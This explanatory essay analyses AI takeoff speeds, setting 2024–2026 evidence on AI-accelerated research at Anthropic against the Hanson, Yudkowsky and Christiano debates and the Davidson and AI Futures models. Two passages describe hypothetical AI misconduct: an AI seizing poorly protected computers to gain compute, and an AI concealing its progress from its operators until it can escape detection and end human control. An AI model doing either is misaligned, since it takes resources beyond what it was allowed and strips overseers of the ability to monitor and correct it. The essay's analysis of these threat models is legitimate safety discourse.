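Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, and the number of experiments doesn't change, algorithms improve with the square root of labour. Progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the company needs even more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra estimates that each researcher would have to do perhaps ten days' work in a day.

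Anthropic's staff say informally that the latest internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging, but both figures are weak. Cotra's depends on assumptions about how far labour can replace experiments, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the figure. It suggested asking the employees who had thought most about the question and allowing for low-value work that nobody would have done without AI. METR (2026) also urged caution about such estimates. In the survey behind the fourfold figure, only 4 of 18 people thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on its harness.

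Forecasters had expected a smaller effect. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz cites, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment.

### More code and more progress

Companies can count AI-written code more easily than they can measure research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Winsome Marketing's summary of *When AI builds itself*. By September, Claude's share was above 90 per cent. According to an October securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

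| What increased | Factor |
|---|---|
| Speed of code after Mythos Preview optimised it, in one internal test | 52 |
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | More than 45 |
| Code per engineer, May 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Productivity with Mythos Preview, by staff's own estimate | About 4 |
| Pace of capability progress since October 2025 | About 2 |

The figures cover different periods, but they get smaller as they get closer to what matters. On the first row's test, a skilled person reaches a factor of about four in four to eight hours. That test is also the kind of task that suits AI best, because a computer can check the result in seconds.

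Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined how well growth in code output measures growth in research output. If the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, each piece of code needs a fixed amount of thinking, discussion and testing. A team that used to spend half its time on coding could then at most double its code output, however fast AI wrote the code. Anthropic's code output has risen far more than that, so the bottleneck can't be that strict. People must be writing code they once would have thought not worth the effort, and such code probably adds less to research than the code they wrote before. For example, a team may test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

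A milder assumption is that research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and that people can partly replace one with the other. Output then grows as the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code would bring 2.8 times the output, and 45 times the code would bring 6.7 times. The 6.7 figure is within Cotra's range of four to nine, before the allowance for harder ideas. However, the square root is a guess, and a count of code also includes product work unrelated to research.

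Anthropic has therefore also tried to measure who leads the research. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, based on ratings from its own models. Doing that share instantly would by itself make research only about 1.35 times as fast, so a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI also helps a great deal with the 74 per cent that people still lead.

### Whether the gains go beyond checkable work

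METR's assessment covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether AI is improving as fast at the less clearly defined parts of research. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's broader update, whose title describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". On tasks that require judgement, AI failed to design any useful new tests, and Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

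Reinforcement learning works best with quick, checkable results, and choosing a research direction gives none. If the speed-up depends on checkable work, it may weaken as that work becomes a smaller share of what remains to be done. If practice at checkable tasks also improves judgement, the speed-up might instead spread to work that is harder to check, but the update shows that judgement still lagged in November.

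Revenue, which doesn't depend on any test, gives mixed evidence of a speed-up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up partly because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

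Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, though neither company's growth rate has changed. Later figures also weaken the case that revenue growth has accelerated. Anthropic's November securities filing shows revenue growth of about 47 per cent in the third quarter, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, down from about 144 per cent in the second quarter.

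### A step, a change of rate or an early loop

The record contains two modest steps. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the earlier trend. The step from GPT-4o to o1 was equal to about 16 months of progress at the pace before April 2024, or about five months at the faster pace that followed, after subtracting the seven months between the releases. Neither would have qualified as a jump in AI Impacts' history of technology, which counted only jumps of ten years or more.

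The changes in the rate of progress matter more. The 2024 speedup is well established for programming and mathematics, and reinforcement learning explains it better than feedback does. The speedup at Anthropic is likely but less certain, because estimates range from almost none to nearly threefold. If METR is right about AI's share, the Anthropic speedup comes from a feedback loop, in which AI models help people make better models faster than they could alone.

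A feedback loop can speed up progress without causing it to keep accelerating. If AI's help grows only as fast as ideas get harder to find, progress settles at a new, faster rate. The loop would be sustaining its own acceleration only if the pace kept rising, for example from twice the old rate to three times and then four. METR's public estimate is a single average for a whole year, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic was faster in October 2026 than in March.

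Cotra thinks the effect could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that each improvement in AI will speed up researchers more than harder ideas slow them down, and the published figures don't establish this. The staff estimates suggest that AI's help is growing, from about fourfold with Mythos Preview to twelvefold with the latest internal models, but some of that growth is needed just to keep progress at twice its old pace.

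The newest evidence is Anthropic's November model, which 机器之心 reports scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. METR had finished its work at the company before the model appeared. The new model could be the first sign that the pace of progress is still rising, or it could be a single model far above the trend line, like Mythos Preview, whose significance became clear only after other models followed.

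## How the argument compares with fast and slow takeoff

Researchers disagree about what would happen if one company doubled its pace. Some have long expected years of AI-assisted research before anything dramatic happens, which is usually called slow takeoff. Others have expected that phase to be very short, which is usually called fast takeoff. Both views involve accumulation, and much of the dispute is about who accumulates what and how quickly others can use it.

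### Content or architecture

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated fast and slow takeoff on a blog they shared. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins by contrasting animals, whose learning mostly dies with them, with humans, who build on earlier discoveries even though their brains have hardly changed. Yudkowsky compares human progress to leaping from island to island, finding ever better islands but never getting better legs. An AI that could redesign itself would also improve its legs, meaning the intelligence it uses to make discoveries.

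Later that year Yudkowsky predicted that at some point a single AI would far surpass everything else on Earth within weeks or even hours. Most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected mainly to the idea that it would happen in one place. He estimated from past changes in economic growth that the next great innovation might make the world economy double every month. He found it much harder to believe that one project could improve so fast that no other had time to react.

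Hanson's main reason was that a capable mind needs a huge amount of content, meaning facts, skills and habits of attention. In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules. It improved itself for a while, then ran out of improvements. Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and started Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this lesson plausible. In a later essay he compared minds to cities. A city works well when people have got a great many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theorist to design one that is suddenly worth far more than New York.

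Yudkowsky thought an AI's architecture, or basic design, mattered far more, and called nearly everything in Cyc fake knowledge. He argued that replacing all the English words in Cyc with random strings would leave it able to do almost nothing, whereas a chess program would play as well as before. Hanson answered that the same replacement would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky expected different designs to store knowledge in incompatible forms, so that two AIs that had each learned the concept of an apple could not exchange it. Each system's gains would stay with that system. Hanson expected developers to settle on common standards, as they do in most technologies. He also expected that groups that shared their improvements would beat loners who started from scratch.

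### Overhangs and the narrow path between them

Yudkowsky's own argument also includes accumulation, in the form of overhangs. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes a hypothetical AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly protected computers across the internet, or rents more. If ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would still shrink to five. Each later improvement would also apply to all the new hardware. Yudkowsky suggests that experimental results people have collected but not used well are a less obvious overhang, because a better reasoner could draw conclusions from them without waiting for new experiments.

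One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that they expected the code of a working AI to be short and already well optimised, with nearly all of the mind in a vast number of learned coefficients. Rewriting the code would then gain little, and the AI might not understand the coefficients well enough to improve them. The AI would also have to test its ideas in the world. This objection fits today's language models well. AI companies mostly get better models by training them, which takes far longer than editing a program.

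Yudkowsky also argued that a process that feeds into itself should either stop improving or explode. A gradual rise would require exactly the right diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky called the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". A loop strength of exactly one is indeed a special case in the growth equation, but a large, limited improvement can be gradual across a much wider range of strengths. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes about 30 years at a loop strength of 0.7, 10 years at 1, a little under 5 years at 1.3, and two years at 2. For the whole rise to take only weeks, the first doubling would have to be very short too.

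### What slow takeoff means

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano made the slow-takeoff view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually has almost as much effect. So before anyone builds AI that can double output in a year, somebody should have built AI that makes the economy grow much faster than it does now.

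According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, world output doubles about every 25 years. That is growth of roughly 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, a rate no large economy has kept up for long.

Suppose AI made the growth rate double every year, from 3 per cent to 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96. Output would more than double between the start of the second year and the end of the fifth, before it first doubled within a single year. Christiano would therefore call this takeoff slow, although the economy would go from ordinary growth to almost doubling every year in about five years. If the growth rate quadrupled every year instead, from 3 per cent to 12, 48 and 192, the takeoff would be fast, because output would double in the fourth year without having doubled over the four years before.

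The term "slow takeoff" has caused a lot of confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people hear "slow" and assume powerful AI is a long way off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast". Christiano thinks slow takeoff means that AI changes the world sooner, because weaker systems already have large effects. Yudkowsky objects that people who hold this view usually expect those effects at a later date than he does.

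The test measures economic output, so it can't show whether AI progress jumps suddenly. If a company made a huge advance overnight but businesses needed years to adopt it, output might rise gradually and the takeoff would count as slow. The takeoff might count as fast even if AI improved smoothly, because regulators could keep it out of most industries until it was far beyond human ability.

The distinction still matters for preparation. In a slow takeoff, people can study AI slightly weaker than humans, and governments have time to respond, but no single group controls the outcome. In a fast one, developers have to solve the safety problems in advance, and whoever builds the first such system may control what happens next. Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*.

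### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over these claims in a long written conversation. Yudkowsky mainly objected that a small difference in technology can have an enormous effect. He said nobody made a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled 10 per cent as many transactions. The first nuclear reactor did have a predecessor that almost worked, but this was the same pile of uranium an hour earlier. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows if each leads to 1.001. Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the mediocre phase might last only a month, or even an hour.

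The reactor example illustrates a threshold but doesn't show how fast AI would improve after crossing one. With a factor of 1.001 per generation, a reaction grows about 2.7 times larger over a thousand generations. A reactor can complete a thousand generations within minutes, but if each generation were a new AI model that took three months, they would take 250 years. AI progress would explode soon after crossing the threshold only if the factor were well above one or the generations were very short.

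Christiano's main reply was that he expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, just as human culture overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. He argued that it would be strange for AI to overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, because a slower AI would already have done so. In a separate discussion of this point with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicts that AI will initially improve itself at the pace people had been improving it.

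On Christiano's view, AI might take 12 months to become twice as good at research, then 6 months to double again, then 3. That corresponds to a loop strength of 2. In the equation, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months, with the first two taking 18 months. So the slow view can also end in what feels like an explosion. It differs from Yudkowsky's view mainly in that there would be a year or more of unmistakable acceleration beforehand.

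Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would show such an acceleration, because regulation holds back so much of it. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but approval takes far longer, so faster design hardly matters. He expected world output to keep growing at about its usual rate until AI suddenly ended human control. Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and he doubted that every country would block all of these.

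An AI could also hide its progress. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to do nothing suspicious, since its operators would probably catch it. Once it could hide everything, it could act undetected, and its behaviour would change abruptly even if its abilities had risen smoothly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about where the decisive invention would come from. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers worked in a small, unusual area of transport while most of the money went elsewhere. He thought somebody might likewise spend $1 billion on the right path to powerful AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by then and to have explored every promising path. He thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead because a large laboratory took over a problem that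 individual programmers had worked on before, and that even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress.

Christiano made two concessions that matter for the argument from accumulation. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. In both cases, people would suddenly start using money or AI ability that had gone unused. Christiano therefore also expects a jump when such an overhang is large enough.

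### Takeoff in numbers

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a model by Tom Davidson that estimates the length of takeoff, defined as the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. The model mainly tracks effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms. The length of takeoff depends on how much additional effective compute the later AI needs and how fast effective compute grows.

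Suppose that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years. If AI also speeds up research, so that each tenfold increase takes 25 per cent less time than the one before, the transition takes about two years and nine months. Davidson's own estimates gave about three years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expected clearly superhuman AI within another year. The essay compares this kind of progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

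Davidson's model includes the loops in which AI improves algorithms, helps design chips and makes the economy richer, which pays for larger training runs. It has no separate stocks of user data or on-the-job experience, so it can't show what would happen if AI suddenly began to pool what its copies learn. Its curves are also smooth, so a visible jump is possible only if the gap between weaker and stronger AI is small. If the gap were tenfold instead of 10,000-fold, a company that used ten times as much effective compute for each new model as for the last could cross it in one release. Yudkowsky's comparison of humans and chimpanzees is in effect an argument that the gap is small.

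The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, looks more closely at the research inside a leading company. In the model it published in December 2025, AI first takes over coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing the right experiments), and finally improves itself until it far surpasses people. The model uses METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will be able to take over coding, and it accounts for limited computing power for experiments. It leaves out AI that designs or manufactures chips, and it has no separate stocks of data or experience.

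In the last stage of this model, progress accelerates explosively if AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and slows down otherwise. This is the same loop-strength condition, applied to the quality of AI researchers instead of their number. As in Davidson's model, progress can become extremely fast without a true discontinuity.

| View | What drives progress | Is a jump likely, and where? | What should come first? | Could one developer pull far ahead? |
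|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | A large stock of content from many sources | Not in a single AI, though the whole economy may speed up greatly | Shared standards and growing stocks of knowledge | Unlikely, because the others share improvements |
| Yudkowsky | Better architecture, then AI that redesigns itself | Yes, once AI can do AI research well | Perhaps nothing that people recognise as a warning | Yes, far enough to take over the world |
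| Christiano | Heavy investment and many small improvements | Probably not, unless people leave something valuable unused | Years of increasingly useful AI and much faster economic growth | Unlikely in a crowded field |
| Davidson | Computing power and better algorithms, increasingly with AI's help | Only if the gap between weaker and stronger AI is small | AI that does a growing share of valuable work | The model doesn't settle this |
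| AI Futures Project | AI that takes over coding and then research taste | No step, but possibly an explosion late in the process | Automated coding | The model follows one leading company |
| Accumulation | Stored data, tools, experience and research results | Yes, if an overhang is released | Growing stocks and stronger or faster loops | Yes, if it can keep its stock to itself |

### Why accumulation fits neither camp

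The argument from accumulation is compatible with both fast and slow takeoff, because different stocks build up in different ways. A stock that grows slowly and that everyone can use, such as published research, should produce gradual progress across the field, because each result adds little to what is already there and rivals benefit at about the same time. Hanson and Christiano expect something close to this.

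An overhang has the opposite effect, because a stock that took decades to build can become useful all at once. The jump would be larger if the stock built up more slowly and went unused for longer. So slow accumulation is not in itself evidence for a slow takeoff.

Once a loop is strong enough to sustain itself without any overhang, the generation time determines whether the fast or slow takeoff camp will seem to have been right. If each round took a year, progress could stay slow enough for governments to follow for a long time, but with daily rounds it might look much like what Yudkowsky described.

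Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of landscape for AI progress, which differ in how easily one developer could pull ahead. In a smooth landscape, no developer wins everything, even if none of them share their results. In a somewhat steep one, a developer that keeps its results to itself can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. In a landscape with cliffs, a single discovery can put one developer out of reach, even if everyone has shared all earlier results. Yudkowsky thinks AI progress has cliffs, whereas accumulation without an overhang mostly fits the somewhat steep landscape.

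The strength of the loop determines how much a head start matters. Suppose two developers follow the same growth equation, but one stays six months behind and learns nothing from the leader. If the leader's first doubling takes a year, its AI is about 1.4 times as good as the follower's at the end of that year, whether the loop strength is 0.7, 1 or 1.3. After five years, the ratio is 1.2 at a strength of 0.7, 1.4 at a strength of 1, and 22 at a strength of 1.3.

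Sharing would close that gap, but it wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down. In Burtsev's model, it could even push two companies past the threshold together. The takeoff could then be both very fast and widely shared, which neither camp usually has in mind. Hanson comes closest to describing this, since he combined monthly doublings of the economy with the view that no single AI would take over.

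### What the events of 2024 to 2026 bear on

The clearest evidence is about how long AI stays mediocre at improving itself. If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, this phase has lasted about a year, with people still leading most of the research. That supports Christiano and counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion of a month or an hour. Yudkowsky could reply that he meant a different process. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for AI that rewrites its own thinking, whereas Ord uses the term even when people still do almost all the work.

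Christiano also predicted that coding assistants would improve gradually and that AI would pass through the human range slowly on many tasks. Coding assistants improved step by step but quickly, as the rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's code shows. In 2021 Christiano guessed that income from OpenAI's coding model Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. The revenue of leading AI companies grew much faster than that in 2024 and 2025. That revenue comes from much more than coding, but its growth suggests that even people who expected gradual progress underestimated the pace.

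Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about content and architecture. In 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have come much closer to human-level intelligence than Cyc ever did, and nobody typed in their knowledge by hand. But their general learning method needs an enormous amount of content, which many people built up over centuries. Hanson had said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knew, and language models roughly do that by training on human writing.

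The answer to the dispute about sharing is similarly mixed. What a model stores in its weights is of little direct use to a model with a different design, as Yudkowsky expected. But AI systems can also store what they learn as text and code, which other models can use. For instance, the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements to its harness also helped other models. Written notes leave out much of what a model has learned, so a barrier to sharing remains, but it is lower than Yudkowsky thought for tools and higher for skills that are hard to put into words.

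No developer has so far pulled far ahead of the rest, and even the step to Claude Mythos Preview was modest. This is some evidence against cliffs at the levels AI has reached, but much weaker evidence about cliffs at higher levels. Outsiders also can't rule out a larger lead among models that companies have not released.

World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's test does not yet favour either side. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until very late, so ordinary growth in 2026 is no evidence against him. Christiano had complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky's view led to few predictions anyone could check beforehand. They agreed on one possible sign of Christiano's scenario. Yudkowsky said that if AI became so widespread that the world economy grew by 10 per cent in a year, and this wasn't just a recovery from a slump, it would look like the start of that scenario.

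Events in these years also can't show what happens when AI does all of AI research, or when it learns on the job as well as people do. Yudkowsky expects the sharpest break when an AI understands AI research well enough to rewrite the textbook on it, but in late 2026 models were still weak at the parts of research that require judgement.
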